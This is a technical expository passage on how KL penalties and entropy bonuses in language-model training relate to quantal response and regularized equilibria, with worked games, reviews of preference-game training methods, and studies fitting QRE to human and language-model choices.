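The convergence theorems for Q-learning and magnetic mirror descent (MMD) cover players that adapt to each other while they learn, as in self-play and joint training, but not separately trained models that meet later. For example, two developers might each train a model by self-play on the coordination game in which both players earn 1 if they choose the same action, A or B. One developer uses a reference policy that plays A 80% of the time, and the other uses one that plays B 80% of the time. At β = 0.4, each model ends up playing the action its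 reference policy favors 97.8% of the time. Two copies of the same model therefore match in 96% of games, while the two different models match in only 4%.

Separate training does less harm in two-player zero-sum games. If both developers use the same reference policies and temperatures, the KL-regularized equilibrium is unique, so converged policies from different runs still form an equilibrium when paired.

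### A prisoner's dilemma

Two models each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Defecting earns a model 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other model does. Each model's KL-regularized response is therefore the same against every opponent, so even separately trained models reach the equilibrium of this game.

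If the reference model defects 1% of the time, its odds of defecting are 1 to 99, and the penalized solution multiplies these odds by exp(1/β).

| β | Defection, reference 1% | Average payoff, reference 1% | Defection, reference one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.97 | 0.0003% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 1.64 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 1.00 | 99.8% |

A KL penalty keeps rare behaviour rare only while the gain from it is small relative to β. Defection becomes more likely than cooperation once the gain exceeds β times the log of the odds against defection in the reference model. With a gain of 1, this happens when β falls below about 0.22 if the reference model defects 1% of the time, and below about 0.07 if it defects one time in a million. Making defection 10,000 times rarer in the reference model therefore lowers the critical β only by a factor of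 about three. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving β.

### Penalties on tokens and on whole replies

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so the KL divergence between two models' replies equals the sum of their per-token divergences, averaged over replies that the current model writes. Penalizing the divergence of the whole reply therefore has the same optimum as penalizing the sum over its tokens, provided that the training signal for each token includes the penalties on later tokens. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the solution at each step, which multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(Q*/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Q* is the action's value under the best penalized policy.

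The standard objective sums the KL penalty over the tokens of a reply and subtracts it from the reward, but implementations often differ. Some average the penalty over tokens. For a reply of 500 tokens with a divergence of 0.01 at each, the sum is 5, which lowers the reward by 0.5 at β = 0.1, while the average lowers it by only 0.001. Others put each token's penalty directly in the training loss, so a token isn't penalized for the divergence it leads to later. An entropy bonus in PPO's loss differs from one in its reward in the same way.

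The penalty can even pull in a different direction from the one its formula suggests. Many recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples several replies to each prompt and scores each one against the group. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) estimates the penalty at each sampled token as

ρ/π − log(ρ/π) − 1,

which on average equals KL(π ‖ ρ). However, the program learns from the gradient of this estimate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the penalty's contribution to each token's update as β(ρ/π − 1). Averaged over tokens from the current policy, this is the gradient of −βKL(ρ ‖ π), with the two policies swapped. The resulting optimum has the same form as in tree search. If a single token decides whether to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, the models then defect 10% of the time at β = 1, 75% at β = 0.25 and 90% at β = 0.1.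 This penalty restrains rare behaviour less when β is high, but preserves more cooperation when β is low.

### Games between replies

A reward model cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three replies and three groups of people. One group prefers reply 2 to reply 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the last prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups are equally large, every reply beats one rival two-thirds of the time and loses to the other just as often. If the first group is slightly smaller, a reward model gives reply 1 the highest score, and training without a KL penalty leads the language model to choose it every time.

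Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) replaces the reward with a game in which two policies each produce a reply, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its reply. In the example, the Nash equilibrium still mixes almost evenly over the three replies. A KL penalty makes the difference from RLHF smaller. If the first group is one percentage point smaller than a third, the reward of reply 1 is only about 0.01 above average. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy, the RLHF policy then chooses reply 1 37% of the time.

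With a penalty on both players, the equilibrium policy of the preference game satisfies

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/β),

where P(y ≻ π) is the probability that people prefer y to a reply drawn from π itself. The reward now depends on the policy, which makes this a true equilibrium condition. Munos and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls it a QRE and writes that all the game-theoretic NLHF algorithms it discusses target it. In the stricter usage it is a KL-regularized equilibrium, because the reference model is not uniform.

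Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, resembles MMD, but the model plays against a blend of its current policy and the reference policy. After T steps with exact probabilities, the divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, this bound falls below 0.01 only after about 80,000 steps.

Munos and colleagues also trained models to summarize text and had a larger language model judge the results. The judge preferred the best Nash-MD model to an RLHF model 60% of the time, compared with 49% for pure self-play and 15% for a model trained only against the reference model, a fixed opponent. They do not conclude that NLHF is better than RLHF, because the two methods relied on different preference and reward models.

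In deployment, such a model answers users, and no rival submits a reply. The equilibrium determines how to weigh people's conflicting preferences about text, but it does not predict how the model would behave in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Removing the penalty from the preference game

In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) seek the Nash equilibrium of the unpenalized preference game. Like DeepNash, their method repeatedly finds a KL-regularized equilibrium and makes it the next reference policy. They prove that this sequence converges to the unpenalized game's equilibrium. The linear rate they report applies within each round, and their theorem gives no rate for the whole sequence. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also defines the penalized game around an arbitrary reference policy, which such rounds require.

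In a safety test with a 2-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o preferred the replies of the model trained for three rounds in 80% of comparisons and those of the starting model in 10%. Keeping the reference policy fixed gave clearly worse results.

To save memory, however, Wang and colleagues freeze the opponent together with the reference policy during each round. This fixes the payoffs, so the model learns a KL-regularized response to its earlier version, π, instead of an equilibrium. With exact probabilities, each round adds a multiple of P(y ≻ π) to the log-probability of reply y. This is ordinary mirror descent, which spirals outward when the equilibrium is a mixture over a cycle of preferences. The convergence theorem does not cover this shortcut. If a single reply beats all others, the shortcut can still find it with small enough steps, so it may work well where preferences are mostly consistent.

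### Longer games learned from records

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* studies games with several steps and proposes conversations and tool use as applications. Its algorithms estimate a KL-regularized equilibrium from recorded games. They work backwards from the last step. At each step, they estimate the payoff of each pair of actions, solve the game with the KL penalty, and pass its value to the step before. Earlier methods subtracted a safety margin from payoffs that the records cover poorly. The KL penalty has a similar effect because it keeps actions rare if the reference policy rarely takes them.

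The main theorem states that the error falls as 1/n rather than the usual 1/√n. But its condition, as printed, implies that 4H² log(1/α) is at most 1, where H is the number of steps and α is the smallest positive probability in the reference policies. If a reference policy ever mixes, α is at most ½, and the condition fails even for a single step. The theorem therefore applies only to deterministic reference policies, and players can never deviate from these under a KL penalty. A separate result, which does not need this condition, shows that the current self-play policies converge to the KL-regularized equilibrium of the estimated game if the step sizes are suitable. The paper measures error in the penalized game, so even zero error would leave the exploitability that the penalty causes.

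### A game inside one language model

A language model may rank answers differently when producing an answer than when judging whether a given answer is correct. *The Consensus Game* reconciles the two rankings through a game played by a "generator" and a "discriminator". The generator receives a random instruction to give either a correct or an incorrect answer. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both get a payoff of 1 if the guess is right.

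This coordination game has absurd equilibria. For the question of where Barack Obama was born, the generator could answer Nairobi when told to be correct and Honolulu when told to be incorrect, and the discriminator could label Nairobi correct and Honolulu incorrect. A KL penalty toward the model's original probabilities favours the sensible convention. The program runs 5,000 iterations of piKL with a penalty weight of 0.1 and ranks the candidate answers by the result, without changing the model's weights.

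As with piKL in Diplomacy, the learning procedure provably converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria of the penalized game. Because the players share a payoff, an earlier theorem would also guarantee convergence to a regularized Nash equilibrium if the penalty were slightly smoothed. The program omits this smoothing, but its policies converged well in practice. The follow-up *Truth or Deceit* (2024) proves that its version of the game has more than one equilibrium, so it requires the generator to respond differently to the two instructions.

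The method raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, on difficult science questions from 47% to about 58%. Most of this gain came from comparing an answer's probability under the "correct" and "incorrect" prompts, which gave 56.5% without the equilibrium search. The search helped more on some other tests. On a broad knowledge benchmark, for example, LLaMA-13B scored 45.1% with the search and 41.9% with the best simpler method.

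### Groups of language-model agents

The consensus game has two players that share one model. DICE, Xie and colleagues' method for teams of agents, targets a QRE in which the temperature can differ between agents and situations. One version leaves the language models unchanged and learns which settings to run them with, such as sampling randomness and tool access. Each agent chooses from a short list of these settings using an exact logit response to their learned value estimates. The other version fine-tunes the models' token probabilities and only approximates the theoretical update. The logit response excludes later entropy bonuses from an action's value, so in tasks with several steps its fixed point is an agent QRE.

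The equilibrium is unique if the lowest temperature exceeds a constant that measures how strongly the agents' choices reinforce each other. Under Xie and colleagues' definition, this constant is zero in one-shot two-player zero-sum games, where the payoff terms cancel, and positive in coordination games, so cooperative teams need a high temperature to meet this condition. However, Xie and colleagues describe a constant of zero as the fully cooperative case.

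| Method | What the players do | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF or training on checkable answers | One model maximizes a fixed reward | Regularized decision |
| Nash learning from human feedback | A model competes with a blend of itself and the reference model | KL-regularized equilibrium |
| Magnetic preference optimization | A model competes with earlier versions of itself | Nash equilibrium without a penalty |
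| Offline zero-sum Markov games | Two policies learn from recorded games | KL-regularized equilibrium |
| Consensus game | Two roles of one model agree on answers | Coarse correlated equilibrium of the penalized game |
| DICE | Several agents choose settings or tokens | QRE with several temperatures |

### What current training recipes do to the prediction

Some published recipes keep the penalty and others drop it. *DAPO* (2025) points out that leading developers conceal many details of their recipes. The table applies several options to the prisoner's dilemma, assuming that training converges and that the reference model defects 1% of the time.

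| Recipe | Predicted defection |
|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1, fixed reference | 2.7% |
| KL penalty, β = 1, ten rounds with a new reference each time | 99.6% |
| Entropy bonus, temperature 1, no KL penalty | 73% |
| Neither penalty nor bonus | 100% |

*DAPO*, an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 50 points on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that without the penalty a model may drift into incoherent or irrelevant output.

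Without a penalty, the reference model affects training only as the starting point, but its influence can last. Under the idealized exponential learning rule, a model trained for time t on fixed rewards has the same policy as the penalized solution with β = 1/t. Stopping early therefore works like a penalty that is weaker the longer the model trains. Models that learn from sampled replies may learn rare behaviour even more slowly, because training can reinforce only the replies they sample.

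Other methods keep the penalty but change the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* periodically replaces it with a recent copy of the policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* traces these resets to a method called prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). Without them, the KL term grows until it dominates the loss, and learning slows. If every round converges, each one multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β). After i rounds, the optimum is the same as with a single penalty of β/i, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. In the prisoner's dilemma at β = 1, defection rises to 36% after four rounds. Despite this equivalence, resetting the reference gave better results in that paper's RLHF experiments than lowering β from the start or gradually, apparently because each new reference kept the policy near replies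 that the reward model could judge well.

Many developers also try to prevent entropy collapse, in which the policy becomes nearly deterministic and stops exploring. An entropy bonus counteracts this, but it pulls the policy toward uniform choice, which is a poor reference for text. With 100,000 possible tokens and a temperature of 0.1, a token worth 1 more than each of the others gets a probability of only 18%.

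Other methods try to prevent entropy collapse by changing how much the model learns from each update. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that collapse comes mainly from tokens with positive advantages and suggests changing their weight in the loss. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPO's clipping lowers entropy when it applies to updates with positive advantages and raises entropy when it applies to those with negative advantages. According to *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), *DAPO* was the first to raise the upper clipping limit to prevent collapse, so that unlikely but useful tokens can gain probability faster. These methods can keep a policy random for longer, but they add no fixed bonus to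 the payoff, so there is no temperature to put into the logit formula and no reason to expect a QRE.

### Staying close without a penalty

A model may stay near its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning on example answers or GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept much more of their earlier ability.

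The KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with images of digits and 71% in the language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the toy experiment's figure. In that experiment, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the base model's own predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that distance from the base model matters more than the training method.

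Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the effect to learning from the model's own samples, which favours the solution closest to the base model among those with equally high rewards. If the base model is correct 20% of the time, the closest policy that is always correct is the base model restricted to its correct replies. Its KL divergence from the base model is log 5, or about 1.61. The penalized solution approaches this policy as β goes to zero.

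This tendency only affects the choice between policies that earn equal reward. In the coordination game, both conventions earn the same reward, and models that start with the same policy settle on the convention they already favour. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection always earns more, so staying close to a cooperative base model would mean giving up reward, which unpenalized training does not favour.

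## Fitting quantal response models to people and to language models

Theory predicts a QRE from how players learn. One can also record players' choices and test whether a QRE describes them. Economists have done this with people since McKelvey and Palfrey's first paper on QRE, and several recent studies have done it with language models.

### Estimating a temperature

Maximum likelihood selects the temperature at which the observed choices would have been most probable. If players chose action a n(a) times, and the QRE at temperature τ gives it probability π(a), the log-likelihood is

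Σ n(a) log π(a),

summed over the actions of all players. A program computes the QRE for many values of τ and keeps the one with the highest sum. This also minimizes the KL divergence of the observed frequencies from the predicted ones, which some studies report as a measure of misfit.

Suppose 100 pairs play the worked zero-sum game, and Row chooses H 44 times and Column chooses it 30 times. The log-likelihood is −131.7 at τ = 0.1, −129.9 at τ = 1 and −137.1 at τ = 10. It peaks at about τ = 0.75, where the QRE probabilities of H are 0.438 for Row and 0.302 for Column. The usual 95% interval for τ runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.9, so even 200 choices determine the temperature only loosely.

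### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play a set of games once each. In one game, Row wants to match Column's choice, and Column wants the choices to differ. The table gives both players' prizes as multiples of a base prize.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
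| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Column's prizes do not depend on k, so in the Nash equilibrium Row plays Top half the time for every k. In that equilibrium, Column plays Left with probability 1/k. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* reprints the results for the 50 subjects. Choices were close to even in the symmetric version (k = 2). With the large prize (k = 8), 96% of Row players chose Top. In a third version, where Bottom offered Row's largest prize, 92% chose Bottom.

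A QRE predicts this response to a player's own payoff. If Row plays Top with probability p and Column plays Left with probability q, the conditions are

log(p/(1−p)) = (kq − 1)/τ and log(q/(1−q)) = (1 − 2p)/τ,

with τ in units of the base prize. At k = 2, both probabilities are ½ at every temperature. At k = 8 they are as follows:

| | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% |
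| QRE, τ = 0.1 | 60% | 13% |
| QRE, τ = 0.5 | 82% | 22% |
| QRE, τ = 1 | 84% | 34% |
| QRE, τ = 10 | 57% | 50% |

The QRE predicts the direction of the effect but not its full size. If both players have the same temperature, the predicted probability of Top never exceeds 85%. With only 25 Row players, however, a true probability of 85% would produce 24 or more choices of Top about 9% of the time.

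The model is worse at predicting how behavior changes with the size of the stakes. Multiplying every prize by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten, so a player at τ = 1 should go from 84% Top to 60%. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) tested predictions of this kind in similar games and found little support for them. Allowing temperatures to differ between people improved the fit significantly. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) added risk aversion instead. That model fitted well, and its estimates of risk aversion were stable across games and close to those from auctions and lottery choices.

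### What a good fit can prove

A fitted QRE always matches the data at least as well as the Nash equilibrium it approaches as τ goes to zero, because τ can be set near zero. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) raise a deeper objection in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They prove that if a researcher can freely choose the distribution of the payoff errors, some QRE exactly matches any behaviour in any one-shot game, provided every action has a positive probability. This still holds if the researcher requires the errors to be independent across actions or to have the same distribution for every action, but not if the researcher requires both.

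Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, illustrate the problem with a choice between payoffs of 1 and 2. Suppose the player perceives the payoff of 2 correctly but perceives the payoff of 1 with an error of +2 nine times out of ten and −18 otherwise. The average error is zero, yet the player picks the worse action 90% of the time.

They reply by restricting how players may respond to payoffs. In a regular QRE, choice probabilities change continuously with payoffs, every action has a positive probability, raising an action's payoff makes it more likely, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. Data can contradict what these conditions imply. In the game with k = 8, suppose Row played Top half the time or less. Column would then play Left at least half the time, which would make Top the better action for Row. Row would then have to play Top more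 than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. So Row must play Top more than half the time. Column then plays Left less than half the time, but more than an eighth, because Top must be the better action for Row. Every regular QRE therefore falls within a region that covers less than a fifth of the possible combinations of p and q.

The logit form narrows this region to a curve with one point for each temperature. How much this excludes depends on the game. Haile and colleagues point out that it may exclude little in a symmetric game with two actions, where one temperature has to match only one frequency. They recommend testing predictions across related games, with assumptions about how the errors may change from one game to the next. The failed predictions about the size of the stakes are evidence from this kind of test.

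*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) tests inequalities that any QRE of this type must satisfy across a series of matching-pennies games, so it doesn't have to choose an error distribution. It rejects QRE for the pooled data but cannot reject quantal responses for more than half of the individual subjects.

### Rival explanations

Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed M equilibrium in 2018. It requires only that players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and that their beliefs rank the actions in the same order as correct beliefs would. It has no temperature to fit and predicts a region of policies instead of a single policy.

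Level-k models drop the equilibrium assumption that players predict each other correctly. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level 0, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. In the game with k = 8, a level-1 Row expects 4.5 from Top and 1.5 from Bottom, so it always plays Top. The level-k model accounts for the 96% more easily than a logit QRE does.

Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer combine the two approaches in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*. In their truncated QRE, players make logit responses but underestimate how sharply others respond to payoffs. The cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k, is a special case.

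### Estimates for language models

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, fitted a truncated QRE to 22 language models in 13 games, with 30 trials of each game. They estimated the average depth of reasoning (the level k) and a factor that sets how much the response sharpens with each level. Their τ denotes this average depth, not a temperature. The table gives the estimated depth in the basic version of three types of game.

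| Model | Zero-sum | Cooperation | Mixed motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.13 | 3.39 | 1.33 |
| Claude 3 Opus, told to reason step by step | 4.26 | 0.27 | 1.18 |

The estimates vary so much between games that they hardly describe a stable property of a model. The same prompt raised Claude's estimate in one game and lowered it in another. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a much higher estimate than DeepSeek-V3 in two of the games but a slightly lower one in the third. GPT-4o's estimates were also higher when the prompt gave it a female persona.

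The method also explains some of the variation. Jia and colleagues fitted two parameters separately to each game, but a two-player game in which each player has two actions provides at most two frequencies to fit. In a prisoner's dilemma, defection is best at every level above zero, so a low estimate may mean only that the model often cooperated.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found serious problems in their earlier fits. Kimi K2 returned an empty answer in 1,274 of 1,280 moves of a bluffing game because it ran out of tokens while reasoning. The software silently recorded a default move each time, so the original estimate reflected that default rather than Kimi K2's choices. After the correction, five models had usable estimates, from τ = 0.9 for GPT-4o-mini to 1.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These fits still used a payoff formula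 that differed from the game's actual payoffs. Also, a simple assumption that each model bluffs at a fixed rate predicted new choices at least as well as any QRE they tried.

Their repeated prisoner's dilemma shows that a fitted temperature can be misleading. The best fit was an infinite temperature, which predicts cooperation half the time, but the models cooperated about 90% of the time. Under the payoff formula used in the fit, cooperation was the worse action, and a logit response cannot choose the worse action more than half the time at any temperature.

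Rewording the rules of the bluffing game without changing the payoffs raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8% to about 66%. Claude Haiku's rate stayed near 59%.

The largest comparison with people is in Zhao, Jain and Subramanian's *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026). They collected 201,600 decisions by six versions of GPT-5 in twelve two-action games that people had played in earlier experiments. They fitted a logit QRE to each game and pair of players.

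| Players | Mean KL divergence from the fitted logit QRE |
|---|---|
| People with people | 0.009 |
| Language models with language models | 0.243 |

The misfit is 26 times as large for the language models. Part of the gap may arise because the people played repeatedly and could learn, whereas the models made one-off decisions. Zhao and colleagues also propose an equilibrium that allows the players' choices to be correlated. Even with up to four adjustable parameters in these games, it lowers the models' divergence only to 0.235.

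### Frequencies that only look like mixing

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave Goeree and Holt's game to six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the models reasoned before answering, they chose Top 95% to 99.7% of the time at k = 8, almost exactly like the human subjects. Multiplying the prizes by ten changed each model's average choices by at most 4.4 percentage points, but the prizes were hypothetical.

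The models could resemble people without randomizing. Foster varied the actions' letter labels and their order in the prompt. For 65 of 72 Row prompts with k = 4 or 8, Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 trials. At k = 2, it always chose the action listed first, so its overall rate was 50% only because Foster listed each action first equally often. Fitting a temperature to the pooled choices would treat this variation between prompts as randomness in the model.

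Foster sampled and read 16 of Gemma's replies, and in all of them the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. When Foster gave models a random number generator, Haiku and Luna used it in most decisions and came close to equilibrium. Gemma used it in only 7% of decisions at k = 4 and 8. A model's policy in a game can therefore depend on whether it has such a tool, even with the same training.

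### Three different temperatures

Three quantities in this area have similar names or roles:

- The **sampling temperature** T controls how randomly a language model picks each token. A user can often set it, and it has no units.
- The **fitted temperature** τ describes how strongly choices depend on payoffs. It has the units of the payoffs, such as dollars.
- The **training penalty** β is the weight on the KL penalty, in units of the training reward.

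A simple case links them. Suppose a model answers with a single token, and training with the game's own payoffs has reached the penalized optimum, so that π(a) is proportional to ρ(a) exp(u(a)/β). Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, which gives

π(a) ∝ ρ(a)^(1/T) exp(u(a)/(βT)).

If the reference policy ρ is uniform, fitting a logit model gives a temperature of τ = βT. With β = 0.1, τ is 0.1 at T = 1 and 0.2 at T = 2.

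Actual models rarely meet these conditions. Developers do not usually train them on the payoffs of matching pennies, and the reference model is far from uniform. If a model reasons before choosing, T affects every token of the reasoning, and no simple formula connects T to the final choice. Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected all their main data at T = 1 and note that separating the effect of T from the model's response to payoffs would require access to the model's token probabilities.

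### Payoffs and temperature scale together

A fitted temperature also depends on the units of the payoffs. According to *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), studies of people have put 1/τ between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. For payoffs of about half a cent, measured in dollars, the same range becomes 800 to 3,200.

If the payoffs are unknown, we cannot estimate the temperature from behaviour alone. In the worked zero-sum game, multiplying every payoff by ten and raising τ from 1 to 10 leaves the QRE at 0.466 and 0.311, so we cannot distinguish a player who responds weakly to large payoffs from one who responds sharply to small ones.

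*Blind Inverse Game Theory* estimates payoffs and temperature together by assuming that the overall size of the payoff parameters is known. If the assumed size is twice the true size, the estimated temperature is also twice its true value, however much data there is, though the relative payoffs are still correct. The method also requires that players not choose uniformly, since uniform play is compatible with all payoffs being equal.

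Researchers set the prizes in experiments, but fitting the model in dollars avoids this problem only if the players value outcomes in proportion to dollars. Risk-averse people do not, and Foster's models received no money.

### Why a fit does not reveal the training

Many processes can produce the same choice frequencies. A language model might match a QRE because it learned with an entropy bonus, because it imitates people who respond to their own payoffs, or because its answers vary with the wording of the prompt. A good fit also does not require a training penalty, since Zhao and colleagues found that a logit QRE fitted people, who were not trained with one, far better than it fitted the language models.

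Comparing a model before and after training on known game payoffs would give stronger evidence. If training reached the penalized optimum, log(π(a)/ρ(a)) should increase linearly with each action's expected payoff, with slope 1/β. Retraining with a different β should change the slope to match. The players' policies would be an equilibrium only if every player passed this test against the others' final policies.
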